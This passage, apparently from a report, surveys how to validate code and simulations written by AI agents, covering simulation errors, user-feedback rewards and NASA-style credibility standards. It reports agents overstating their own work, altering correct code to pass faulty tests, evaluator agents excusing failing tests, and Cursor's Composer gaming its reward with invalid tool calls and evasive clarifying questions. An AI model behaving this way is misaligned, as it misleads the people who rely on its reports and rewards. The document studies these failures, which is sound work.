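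Comparisons of average results did not reveal a second fault in the same method. The team found it with simulation-based calibration, a procedure that draws a true parameter value at random, simulates data from it, and records where the true value ranks among the program's estimates. Over many repetitions the ranks should be spread evenly, but here they were skewed to one side.

### Agents' judgement of their own work

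In all but one of the eight projects, people decided when the work was finished, with good reason. The RustQC agent nearly always identified the small differences that remained between its output and the original's, but it tended to call them "acceptable" and declare the task complete. In a side project, an agent said its charts looked right when they had overlapping labels or wrong axes, so a person now inspects more than 900 test charts by eye. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors.

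Tests can also be faulty, and an agent may then damage correct code to pass them. In HelixForge, a check raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents changed the program in response.

In HI.SIM, the exception, the agent chose the test cases itself and worked almost without supervision. The new version's output had to match the old version's byte for byte, so checking it required no interpretation. For tasks like this, an agent's own report may be good evidence if someone can rerun the comparison, although the choice of test cases still matters.

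The contributors reported their own results. Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency and looked at some of the public material, but did not reproduce every benchmark. They gathered the eight projects after the work was done, and OpenAI employees ran or helped run three of them, so the collection cannot show how often such projects succeed. Its descriptions of faults are more persuasive than its speed figures, since contributors had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

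### Errors that survive a build and a run

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, November 2026) is better evidence on how often agents go wrong, because the researchers fixed the tasks and criteria before the main runs. They asked agents based on two Claude models to build simulations of 18 production systems from short descriptions. The systems ranged from a single machine to complete production lines. A separate program ran each finished simulation without relying on the agent's own account of it.

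A model counted as valid if it behaved like a reference model the researchers had written. Its output rate and the share of time its machines were busy had to match within 5%, and its queues and waiting times within 15%. The researchers ran both models 100 times and required the whole 90% confidence interval for each difference to lie inside the margin, so a model was unlikely to pass by chance.

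Of 243 attempts, 207 were valid and 6 produced no model because the agent reached its token limit. The other 30 were silent errors, where the model built and ran but gave a wrong answer. The researchers compared three ways of detecting such errors and also tried them on 45 defects they had planted in correct models.

| Check | Silent errors caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 207 valid models) | Planted defects caught (of 45) |
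|---|---|---|---|
| The model builds and runs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight checks on its behaviour | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with the reference model | 30, by definition | 0, by definition | 32 |

The behavioural checks need no reference model. One looks for workers who are busy while their station is stopped, and it caught all 15 cases of the most common error, in which a worker on a break still counted as working. But the researchers wrote the checks after seeing the agents' mistakes, so the checks would probably catch fewer new mistakes than their result of 16 out of 30 suggests. The reference comparison missed 13 planted defects, presumably because those defects did not change the measured quantities by more than the margins.

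Most of the errors the behavioural checks missed were misreadings of the task. In one task description, the researchers wrote that "demand has doubled", but the supplied model already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled the demand again. The resulting models were internally consistent, so no check on the model alone could reveal the error. The reference comparison revealed it only because the researchers knew what they had meant. A factory manager who gave the same instruction would have to compare the simulated demand with the real order book.

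### An error in the expert's model

The researchers also gave an agent the much larger job of rebuilding a published simulation of a robotic welding workshop from a 2,400-word description. The simulation estimates how many working days are needed for the parts of one offshore wind turbine foundation. The published model gave 4.84 days. Three versions that the agent wrote from scratch in Python agreed with one another, giving between 5.11 and 5.14 days, but their estimates were about 6% higher than the original.

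That pattern suggested that the error was in the original model. A stage-by-stage comparison showed that the original reserved the wrong crane during one operation. The corrected model gives 4.98 ± 0.06 days, and nine further agent-built models based on the corrected description give results within about 0.4% of that figure.

An independently built second model can therefore test an expert's model as well as an agent's. Each Python version took about a quarter of an hour to build and cost about two dollars. But the final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote the description from the original model, which one of them had helped to create, and adjusted two other rules in the description to match it before the last runs. Any mistaken assumption about the workshop carried over from the original into the description would appear in all ten models.

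Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira call their test "Verification, not validation" because they compared models only with other models. Their procedure follows most of the six steps and could be used for validation if the models were compared with a working factory instead.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A comparison can succeed under every tested condition and still mislead users about where else the result holds. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this in a physics simulation. Coding agents had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, using the times at which the particles' light reached a detector in ice. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts and two Gemini 2.5 models made eight.

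In 4 of the 20 attempts and 3 of the 8, the agent reached a result that was supported by the data it cited, but gave an explanation that its own data contradicted. In three of the Claude attempts, the agent made the same mistake. It measured the fraction of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of an event's total duration, found that this fraction was higher for electrons at 10 m, and concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

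| Share of the light that arrives early | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 20–25% of the event, at 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| In the first 20–25% of the event, at 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| In the first nanosecond, at 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The last row shows that muons produce the sharper burst. Electron events at 10 m contain about eight times as many light particles as muon events, and a few late ones stretch the event's duration, so most of the others fall in its first quarter. At 25 m both kinds of event contain only about four light particles, and the difference disappears. The agents' measure does separate electrons from muons at 10 m, but anyone who trusted their explanation would wrongly expect it to work at 25 m too.

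Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation under changed conditions. A reviewer uses the explanation to predict which way a result should go at a nearby setting that the agent did not use to support its claim. The reviewer checks the prediction against existing data or one more simulation run, and sends the claim to a person if the prediction fails. For example, one Gemini agent argued that light from electrons always arrives over a longer period than light from muons, but its own data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 m.

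The same test would expose the flaw in the ball program, which matched a 100 m drop only because someone had lowered g. For a 10 m drop, the program predicts a fall time that is far too long.

The changed-conditions test caught four of the seven cases. Eulig caught the three in the table by recalculating the share of light in the first nanosecond, which requires knowing in advance what the agent should have measured. Eulig was the only person who classified the attempts, and did so before either check, so the checks may do less well on new cases. An explanation can also pass the changed-conditions test at one new setting and fail it at another.

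Eulig accepts that checking results alone is defensible when the conditions of use match those of the test. For example, a team that will only ever place its detector 10 m away can use the agents' measure without understanding it. Understanding it becomes important when someone extends the result beyond the conditions in which it was validated, as scientists usually want to do.

### Replay, shadow running and staged release

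Developers of ordinary software have their own ways of testing under operating conditions, and they often use the old version of the program as the referent.

In a replay, developers record the inputs that reached the old version, such as a month of orders, and run the new version on them. They compare the two sets of results and investigate each difference, which may be a new fault or the correction of an old one. Nobody depends on the new results yet, so developers can repeat the replay after every change.

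Shadow running sends each live request to both the old and new versions of the code. Users receive only the old version's answer, and the developers compare the two answers. This tests the new version on current data and, if it runs on the same hardware, under the real load. The developers have to stop the new version from acting on the outside world, or a customer might pay twice.

In a staged release, developers first give the new version to a small share of users and watch for crashes, delays and complaints. If these stay within limits set in advance, the developers extend the release to more users. Otherwise, they return everyone to the old version.

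| Method | Inputs | Answers that users receive | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded from past use | The old version's | New kinds of input, and users' reactions |
| Shadow running | Live | The old version's | Users' reactions |
| Staged release | Live | The new version's, for some users | Rare faults, and wrong answers that nobody notices |

Users' reactions change the inputs. If a new search page returns different results, people will click on different things and type different follow-up searches, none of which appear in a recording. Of the three methods, only a staged release can show whether people find the new version more useful.

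The size of each stage in a gradual release determines which faults are likely to appear. Suppose a site handles 100,000 requests a day and a fault affects one request in 2,000. If 1% of requests go to the new version, it handles 1,000 a day. The chance that the fault occurs at least once that day is then 1 − (1999/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. At 10% of requests, the chance is over 99%. Someone also has to recognize the fault when it occurs. A crash is obvious, but a payroll program that counts breaks as working time will produce plausible payslips, and an employee may be the first to notice. A trial also tests only the tasks that the program performs while the trial runs, so a trial in June does not test the end-of-year accounts.

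RustQC is a documented case of replay with agent-written code. Philip Ewels, who led the project, relied on comparing the program's output with that of the 15 original tools instead of reviewing the code line by line. He ran the nf-core/rnaseq pipeline on recorded public data, first with the original tools and then with RustQC, and had software flag any difference in a value, column, header or file name. The data came from several organisms and laboratory methods, and many unusual cases appeared only in datasets of realistic size. The first version took days to write, and removing the remaining differences took another month.

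On a human dataset of about 186 million reads, the original tools took a total of 15 hours 34 minutes to run, and RustQC took 14 minutes 54 seconds. Li and colleagues report that the numerical results were equivalent. The pipeline's documentation labels the RustQC option experimental, and a laboratory can switch between it and the original tools by changing little more than one line of the pipeline's settings. A cautious laboratory could therefore run both versions on its own samples for a few weeks before relying on RustQC, which would extend the domain of validation to the data it handles.

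## Rewarding agents for evidence from use

Developers use replays, shadow runs and staged releases to decide whether to keep a new version of a program. The evidence from these methods could also be used to score the agent that wrote the program, or to reward it in training. But training needs many rewards, and evidence from use arrives more slowly than test results and usually costs more.

*The Verification Horizon* compares sources of reward by three criteria. Scalability is whether developers can produce the reward signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the signal stays accurate on unusual inputs and when an agent is learning to exploit it. By these criteria, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only part of what users want, while expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too scarce.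 The Qwen Team tried three other sources.

### A judge that operates the program in a browser

A web page can load without errors and still have a menu that doesn't open. The team's first judge for web pages was a language model that read the source code and screenshots and scored each page against a checklist of about 26 items. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on individual pairs of pages only 34% to 41% of the time. Agreement on pairs matters more for a reward because training compares individual attempts. Models trained with judges that used only code and screenshots also learned to write increasingly long code, which raised their scores.

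The team then built a judge that uses the page:

1. A program lists the page's controls, and a language model turns the user's request into a checklist.
2. A planner writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
3. A browser performs the actions and records the screen.
4. A judge model scores the recording and the source code against the checklist. The score is the reward.

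Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent choose each one as it goes, but the planner cannot react to what happens on the page.

With this reward, the model's test scores rose higher than with the earlier judges, and its code did not grow longer. In another experiment, the team generated four pages per request and used the judge to select which ones to train on. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence than its 36-point gain on an automatic benchmark, because that benchmark uses the same kind of judge and repeated runs of a single model differed by up to 30 points.

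An agent might still learn to satisfy this judge with a "Save" button that displays a confirmation but stores nothing, unless the planned actions include reopening the page. The checklist also comes from the request, so the judge mostly performs verification, although it does so on a running program.

### Feedback from users

For general coding work, the team collected 125,528 conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each engineer's reply by what it implied about the assistant's previous response. "The height is still not restricted" counts as negative, and telling the assistant to go ahead with a proposed plan counts as positive. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users tend to move on to the next request without comment both when they are satisfied and when they haven't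 checked the work.

The training method compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. For each response that drew a positive or negative reply, it computes

r = ln(probability under the model / probability under the frozen copy).

Training raises r for responses that users approved and lowers it for responses they rejected. When a response drew a neutral reply, the model just learns to imitate it.

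On a private benchmark, Aone-bench, this method scored 28.1%, 13.3 points more than a model trained to imitate every response in the same conversations. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 5.6 points. Both models learned from the same conversations, so the gains come from the labels and the training method. The labels are a poor guide to which responses to discard. When the team left out every rejected response, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because a rejected response can still contain a lot of good work.

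The team trained the model on a form of validation but evaluated it on task-completion benchmarks, including three versions of SWE-bench that rely on tests. To find out whether users were happier with the new model, the team would need to run a trial with them.

Recorded conversations are hard to game, because nothing the agent does in training can change what the engineers wrote. For the same reason, the agent gets no feedback on new kinds of mistakes. The team decided against training a model to predict users' reactions, because the agent would learn to exploit that model's errors.

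### An agent that inspects a whole project

The third source is for tasks in which an agent builds a complete project from a written specification. An evaluator agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and reports the share of items that passed and an overall score. A score of 8 or more means the project is acceptable.

Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, repaired faults before scoring, or excused failing tests. To measure improvement, the team showed the evaluator up to four versions of each project and checked how often it chose the version that did best on the original project's tests. Better instructions raised this rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

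This comparison uses the original tests as ground truth, so it can only show how well the evaluator substitutes for them. It is a rough substitute, since the projects that Claude Opus 4.7 scored at 8 or more as the evaluator averaged only 0.615 on those tests.

The team used the evaluator to select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number chosen at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 examples helped more than selection, raising the score to 24.75. An agent rewarded directly by this evaluator might learn to write code and explanations that the evaluator tends to score too highly.

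| Source | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser judge | Good, since every step is automatic | Covers behaviour on screen, but only what the checklist mentions | Resisted longer code; planned actions may miss fakes |
| User feedback | Depends on having many users, most of whose replies contain no verdict | Best of the three for faults that users notice | Good for recorded replies; weaker when the agent can influence users |
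| Agent evaluator | Automatic, but each project takes many steps | Limited to the specification | Doubtful, since it has excused real faults |

### Models trained on production use

Some companies go further and train on how people respond to the model in a live product. The most detailed accounts come from Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX acquired in August 2026. The editor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

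Cursor's first such model suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

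The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and benefited mainly from fewer interruptions.

By 2026, Cursor was applying the same idea to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs benchmarks before the next release. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

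*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained a code-completion model on the code its developers finally kept. The company recorded the code around the cursor when the model made a suggestion, waited until the developer moved on, and used the text then in place as the correct answer. Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without this data. The outside result makes it less likely that the model had only learned the habits of Tencent's own staff.

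### Reverted changes and later faults

Code changes are often accepted before anyone has run the code on real data. Later outcomes, such as whether a change is reverted or causes a fault in operation, are closer to what users care about.

*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find bugs, using faults discovered later as the training signal. The method starts from bug fixes and traces each bug back to the change that introduced it. The model sees the project as it was at that change and earns a reward for reporting the bugs that people later fixed. On new examples from the same source, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, but on bugs from Cognition's own code it still scored 0.29 lower on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The model loses reward for correctly reporting a bug that nobody has found yet, because the training data cannot include such bugs.

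Rewarding a coding agent for what later happens to its changes would be harder, because how agents compare depends on which outcome is measured. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that no agent's changes needed more follow-up work within 90 days than people's did, but that projects reverted changes by the agent Devin more often. Devin would therefore do better under a reward based on follow-up work than under one based on reverts.

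Findings also differ on why people later modify agents' code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people most often modify AI-generated files to add features, and human-written files to fix bugs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that found nearly the reverse. The studies follow code for periods from three days to at least five months, and some count lines while others count files or whole pull requests.

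Delay is another obstacle. Cursor's training method needs feedback on the current version of the model. At one new version every five hours, the company could release more than 400 during a 90-day wait to see whether changes are reverted. Late outcomes are more useful for comparing finished models, or for building collections of known faults, as Feng and colleagues did.

The signal is also noisy. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source example of training on live use, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A developer who stops to answer the phone produces the same signal as one who dislikes the suggestion. Later outcomes are noisy too, since a team may revert a good change after cancelling the feature. Random errors average out over many users, but a consistent bias does not. If people routinely keep quick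 workarounds, a model trained on what they keep will learn to write workarounds, a problem that Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

Outcomes get harder to attribute to particular actions as the delay between them grows. If a payroll program fails in December after an agent has made 40 changes to it, someone has to work out which change caused the failure, or whether two changes that were harmless separately caused it together. Dong and colleagues expect this to be a significant problem for work that lasts days or weeks. A company comparing whole models can avoid the problem by randomly assigning users to them, but that comparison doesn't show which of a model's actions caused the results.

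### Privacy and harm to users

Production data includes private code and sometimes passwords or customers' details. Tencent filters out credentials and personal information, and Dong and colleagues say that live sessions require rigorous anonymization. Removing names does not remove trade secrets in the code, and a change of ownership can change who has access to the data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes such a concern at Cursor while SpaceX was buying it. The investigation does not show that any data leaked, but users have reason to ask what they have agreed to share.

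Users also suffer from the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning works by trying varied actions and seeing which do well, so some users will get worse answers than the existing model would have given. A bad suggestion in an editor is a brief distraction, but an agent that changes a payroll system may leave people unpaid before it receives a negative reward. Shadow running avoids this risk but doesn't capture users' reactions. For code with serious consequences, live experiments seem hard to justify unless the developers have already tested the change thoroughly and can undo it quickly.

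### Correcting test scores with a small sample

Developers who can validate only a few results can use those validations to correct a score based on tests. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches and 800 pass their tests. The developers draw 100 of the 1,000 at random and validate them under operating conditions. Of these 100, 80 had passed their tests. Only 50 of those 80 prove fit for use, and none of the other 20 do.

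In the sample, the tests overstated the share of fit patches by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Subtracting this from the pass rate for all 1,000 gives the corrected rate:

0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

In general, let t be 1 if a patch passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and let v be 1 if it is fit for use and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is the average of t over all the patches, minus the average of t − v over the sample. Here t − v is 1 for 30 of the sampled patches and 0 for the other 70, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is

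√(0.21/100) = 0.046,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%.

If the developers ignored the tests and used only the sample, they would again get 0.50, with a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.050. The 900 unvalidated patches therefore improve the precision only slightly, about as much as validating 19 more patches would. They would help much more if the tests were better. For example, if only 10 of the 80 passing patches had been unfit, the standard error would be 0.030 with the tests and 0.046 without them.

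The sample must be random, because validating only patches that users had complained about would exaggerate the problem. It should also include patches that failed the tests, to help detect unfair tests that reject fit patches. None of the 20 failed patches in the sample proved fit, but with a sample this small, up to about 14% of all failed patches could still be fit.

Validation changes what the agent learns only if it separates the passing attempts from one another, so correcting the average score is not enough. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task pass. The advantage formula used in training gives each pass +1 and each failure −1. If the developers lower the reward for every pass from 1 to 0.625, the share of passing patches that proved fit, the advantages stay the same because the formula rescales the rewards. If two of the four passing attempts instead prove unfit and get zero,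 only the two fit ones keep a positive advantage.

Validating a random tenth of the passing attempts could provide that information with less work. A validated attempt that proves unfit would get a reward of −9, and every other passing attempt would get 1. The average reward for unfit code that passes is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, as it should be. But most of these unfit attempts would still get 1 and a few would get −9, so the rewards would be noisy and the agent would need many attempts to learn from them. The advantage formula's rescaling would also distort these averages.

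### Whether a validation measure survives being rewarded

A common objection is that any measure becomes a target once developers reward it, so rewarding validation only gives agents a different measure to game. Experience with live products supports this objection. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that concentrating on the acceptance rate, which Dong and colleagues call "un-gamifiable", can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub added a measure of how much accepted text stays in the code.

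Composer learned to game its rewards in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

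Cursor's researchers reply that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempt at gaming exposes a fault they can fix. But users can only complain about what they notice. In both cases the agent exploited the way Cursor turned users' behaviour into a number. This doesn't show that agents can fake fitness for use itself, but in practice developers can only reward agents based on that measurement.

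One response is to keep changing the conditions of the check, so that an agent that has learned to handle last month's orders faces a new month's. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes using earlier versions of the model to make its checks progressively stricter. New conditions help against an agent that has adapted to particular inputs, but they would not have stopped Composer's clarifying questions, which avoided the penalty whatever the task. An agent may also recognize an artificial environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Cursor researcher says the model sometimes does so and tries tricks there that it does not use in production.

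Developers can also audit the agent on a validation sample that never affects the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the audit result falls, the agent is probably gaming the reward. With two audits of 100 patches like the one above, the difference has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a fall of less than about 13 points could be chance. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 650 patches in each audit.

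The most cautious option is to use validation to score models but not to train them. GitHub does this with its model that suggests a developer's next edit. During reinforcement learning, a language model grades the suggestions against written criteria, which GitHub regularly revises. Staff then try the candidate models in their own work, and the most promising ones handle a small share of real requests. After releasing a model in May 2025, GitHub rejected nearly thirty candidates before replacing it in November. The new model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate.

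Choosing between models still puts some pressure on the validation score. If thirty equally good models each had a score with a standard error of 0.046, luck alone would make the best score about 9 percentage points too high on average. Developers can correct for this by validating the winner again on a new sample. The pressure from selection is much weaker than in training, where the agent gets feedback on every attempt and can learn which actions raise the score. The agent learns nothing directly from the validation results, so developers have to work out why a candidate failed and improve the tests or training data themselves.

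## How engineering standards grade the evidence for a simulation

People who act on a simulation's result often have not seen the evidence for it. The team that produced the result may have compared its program with dozens of experiments or with none. Several engineering organisations have therefore written rules for grading this evidence, so that decision-makers receive the grades along with the result.

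### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to test Crater, so the analysis was far outside the program's domain of validation. The managers who relied on the analysis did not hear all of its assumptions and uncertainties.

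Zang, Barth and colleagues report in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice* that NASA began work on a standard in May 2005 because of the accident and wider concerns about using simulations in critical decisions. The first permanent edition followed in July 2008. The standard's main goal was to make sure that decision-makers learned how credible a result was. Many of its requirements obliged a team only to document what it had done, or to state plainly that it had done nothing, rather than to carry out a particular check.

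### Eleven factors

NASA accepts that nobody can assess a simulation's credibility directly, so the 2024 edition of its standard lists eleven factors that contribute to it. NASA chose factors that are important, largely independent of one another and possible to assess objectively. Five concern how a model is built (its "capability") and six concern a particular use of it (its "results"). Earlier editions assessed everything together at the end, but the 2024 edition separates the two groups because some teams only build models and others only use them.

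NASA requires both assessments when a team reports to decision-makers and recommends grading each factor on five levels, numbered 0 to 4 in its tables.

| Assessment | Factor | What level 4 requires of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Data pedigree | Trace all data used to build the model to the real system, with acceptable accuracy |
| Capability | Verification | Check the whole program by reliable methods and show that every error meets the requirements |
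| Capability | Validation | Show agreement with the real system across its whole range of operation |
| Capability | Technical review | Have independent reviewers approve the work and reproduce its findings |
| Capability | Process management | Use measurements and users' feedback to improve the model and the way the team builds it |
| Results | Use assessment | Stay within the domain of validation, in a use almost identical to earlier ones |
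| Results | Input pedigree | Trace all inputs to the real system, with acceptable accuracy |
| Results | Uncertainty | Carry every known source of uncertainty through to the results and analyse the effect statistically |
| Results | Robustness | Know how the results respond to most of the variables, including most of the influential ones |
| Results | Technical review | As for capability, but covering the use of the model |
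| Results | Process management | As for capability, but covering the use of the model |

Level 0 means "insufficient evidence" for every factor. A program at level 0 may be accurate, but the team cannot show that it is.

The film crew's prediction of an 11.7 s fall illustrates the robustness factor. Lowering the ball's terminal speed by 5% lengthens the predicted fall by about 0.55 s, while raising g by 5%, with the terminal speed fixed, shortens it by only 0.03 s. A crew that knows this will take more care over the terminal speed and distrust a prediction based on a guess at it.

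### Verification and validation side by side

The levels for verification and validation rise in different ways.

| Level | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Informal checks, with some evidence of success | The team has stated the intended use clearly, and the concept and specifications are right for it |
| 2 | Documented checks of every component; most of the important errors meet the requirements | Results agree with measurements of a representative system, for at least some important outputs |
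| 3 | Rigorous checks of every component; all important errors meet the requirements | Results agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range, for all important outputs |
| 4 | Reliable checks of every component; all errors meet the requirements | Results agree with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range, for all outputs |

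Each step up in validation brings the referent closer to the real system in use. For the film crew, an equation that includes air resistance and suits the purpose is enough for level 1. Timing the fall of a similar light ball could raise the program to level 2. Dropping real table-tennis balls from another tower in similar weather could raise it to level 3. For level 4, the crew would need drops from the actual tower that cover every kind of ball and weather it plans to film. Tests in light wind alone would not be enough if the crew will also film in strong wind.

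The verification levels are harder to tell apart. They differ in how many errors have to meet the requirements and in whether the checks are "documented", "rigorous" or "reliable", which two assessors could easily judge differently. By contrast, an assessor can usually settle whether a measurement came from the real system by asking where the team made it.

NASA also accepts a more detailed simulation as the referent at levels 2 to 4, provided that simulation has reached the same level itself. Any chain of such comparisons must therefore begin with measurements. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared agents' factory models with their own reference model, so on that evidence the agents' models could reach no higher level than the reference model had.

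Each project decides in advance what counts as agreement. NASA requires at least partial overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurements. Careless measurements make overlap easier to achieve, as in the film crew's case, so a project with a serious decision to make should set a stricter criterion.

### Three rules for assigning levels

To reach a level, a team has to meet all of that level's conditions. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations* (Blattnig, Green and colleagues, 2008) describes a forerunner of NASA's scale with the same rule and applies it to a statistical study of historical hurricanes. The researcher thought most of the study's validation deserved level 4, the highest. But the study had treated the recorded storm tracks and wind speeds as free of error, and this one simplification limited its validation to level 1.

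The rule prevents a team from making up for a serious omission with extra work elsewhere. It also hides how much the team achieved, so a reader needs the written reasons as well as the number. For this reason, Blattnig and colleagues call their scale "merely a summary".

The concept has to be validated before measurement. A model that has not met the conditions for level 1 cannot receive a higher level, however well its results match the data. The ball program that matches a 100 m drop only because someone lowered g stays at level 0, because its concept of the fall wrongly leaves out air resistance.

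NASA also advises against combining the levels of different factors into one score or comparing them with one another. The original ball program, with the correct g and no air resistance, could reach level 4 for verification but would have level 0 for validation when used for a table-tennis ball. Its average would be 2, the same as for a program with level 2 for both, even though its prediction is off by more than seven seconds. Blattnig and colleagues chose each category to cover something that can make a result untrustworthy even when everything else is excellent. Averaging also requires equal steps between levels, but the levels are only ranked, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

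This is a change of policy. Zang and colleagues list an overall score among the requirements of the 2008 edition.

A project can set a target level for each factor and report it next to the level achieved, instead of averaging the levels. Blattnig and colleagues propose showing a factor in green if it meets its target, yellow if it is one level short, and red if it is further below. Because targets can differ between decisions, level 2 may be enough for one decision but far too low for another.

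### How much rigour a decision needs

Reaching a higher level takes more work. Blattnig and colleagues estimated that reaching level 3 throughout the hurricane study would have taken between 1% and 100% more effort, most likely about 25%. Some of that work, such as properly tracking file versions, would have been easy and useful. Formal quality assurance and outside review would have at least doubled the work in those areas and added little.

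NASA relates the rigour it expects of a simulation to two ratings, the consequence of a bad decision, from negligible to catastrophic, and the simulation's influence on that decision. Influence depends on what other evidence the decision-makers have. It is "controlling" if they have only the simulation, and "negligible" if they have ample tests of the real system in its real environment.

| Influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
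|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Project decides | Full standard | Full standard | Full standard |
| Significant | Optional | Project decides | Project decides | Full standard | Full standard |
| Moderate | Optional | Project decides | Project decides | Project decides | Full standard |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Project decides | Project decides |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Project decides |

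"Project decides" means that the project's managers and NASA's technical authority agree on how much of the standard to apply.

Suppose the film crew now wants to drop a heavy steel ball and uses its program to work out how long a stunt performer has to get clear. A mistake could kill someone, so the consequence is catastrophic. If the crew has no test drops, no data on similar balls and no other model, the program's influence is controlling and the full standard applies. A few timed drops from the tower and plenty of data on similar balls would lower the influence to moderate, but the crew would still have to meet the full standard. With ample test drops of the same ball from the same tower, the influence would be negligible, and the crew could agree on less than the full standard.

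If the worst outcome were a cheap retake, the consequence would be minor, so the full standard would not automatically apply even if the program were the only evidence.

The crew can thus respond to a high rating by gathering stronger evidence about the program, or by gathering evidence about the ball directly and relying less on the program. When test drops are easy to run, the direct evidence is usually the better choice.

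### Sandia, ASME and the FDA

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published its Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007. Its authors were Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, and Blattnig and colleagues name their work as a particular influence. Sandia grades six elements from 0 to 3:

- how faithfully the model represents the system's geometry
- how faithfully it represents the physics and materials
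- code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program
- solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result
- validation
- the treatment of uncertainty and sensitivity

Sandia grades geometry and physics separately. NASA covers them mainly through the concept behind the model, but it gives separate grades for the origin of the data, technical review and management. Sandia's approach suits engineers who want to know which part of a simulation to improve, while NASA's is more helpful to a manager judging a team's work from outside.

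ASME's V&V 40 standard covers physics-based models of medical devices. A team first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question. The team then rates the model's risk by how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, much as NASA does. V&V 40 has no universal set of levels, so for each credibility factor the team describes several options of increasing rigour and chooses one that suits the risk. The resulting grades fit the problem better but are harder to compare between projects.

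The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted these ideas to AI in a draft of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It concerns AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery, as well as office uses such as drafting documents. A company would follow seven steps:

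1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

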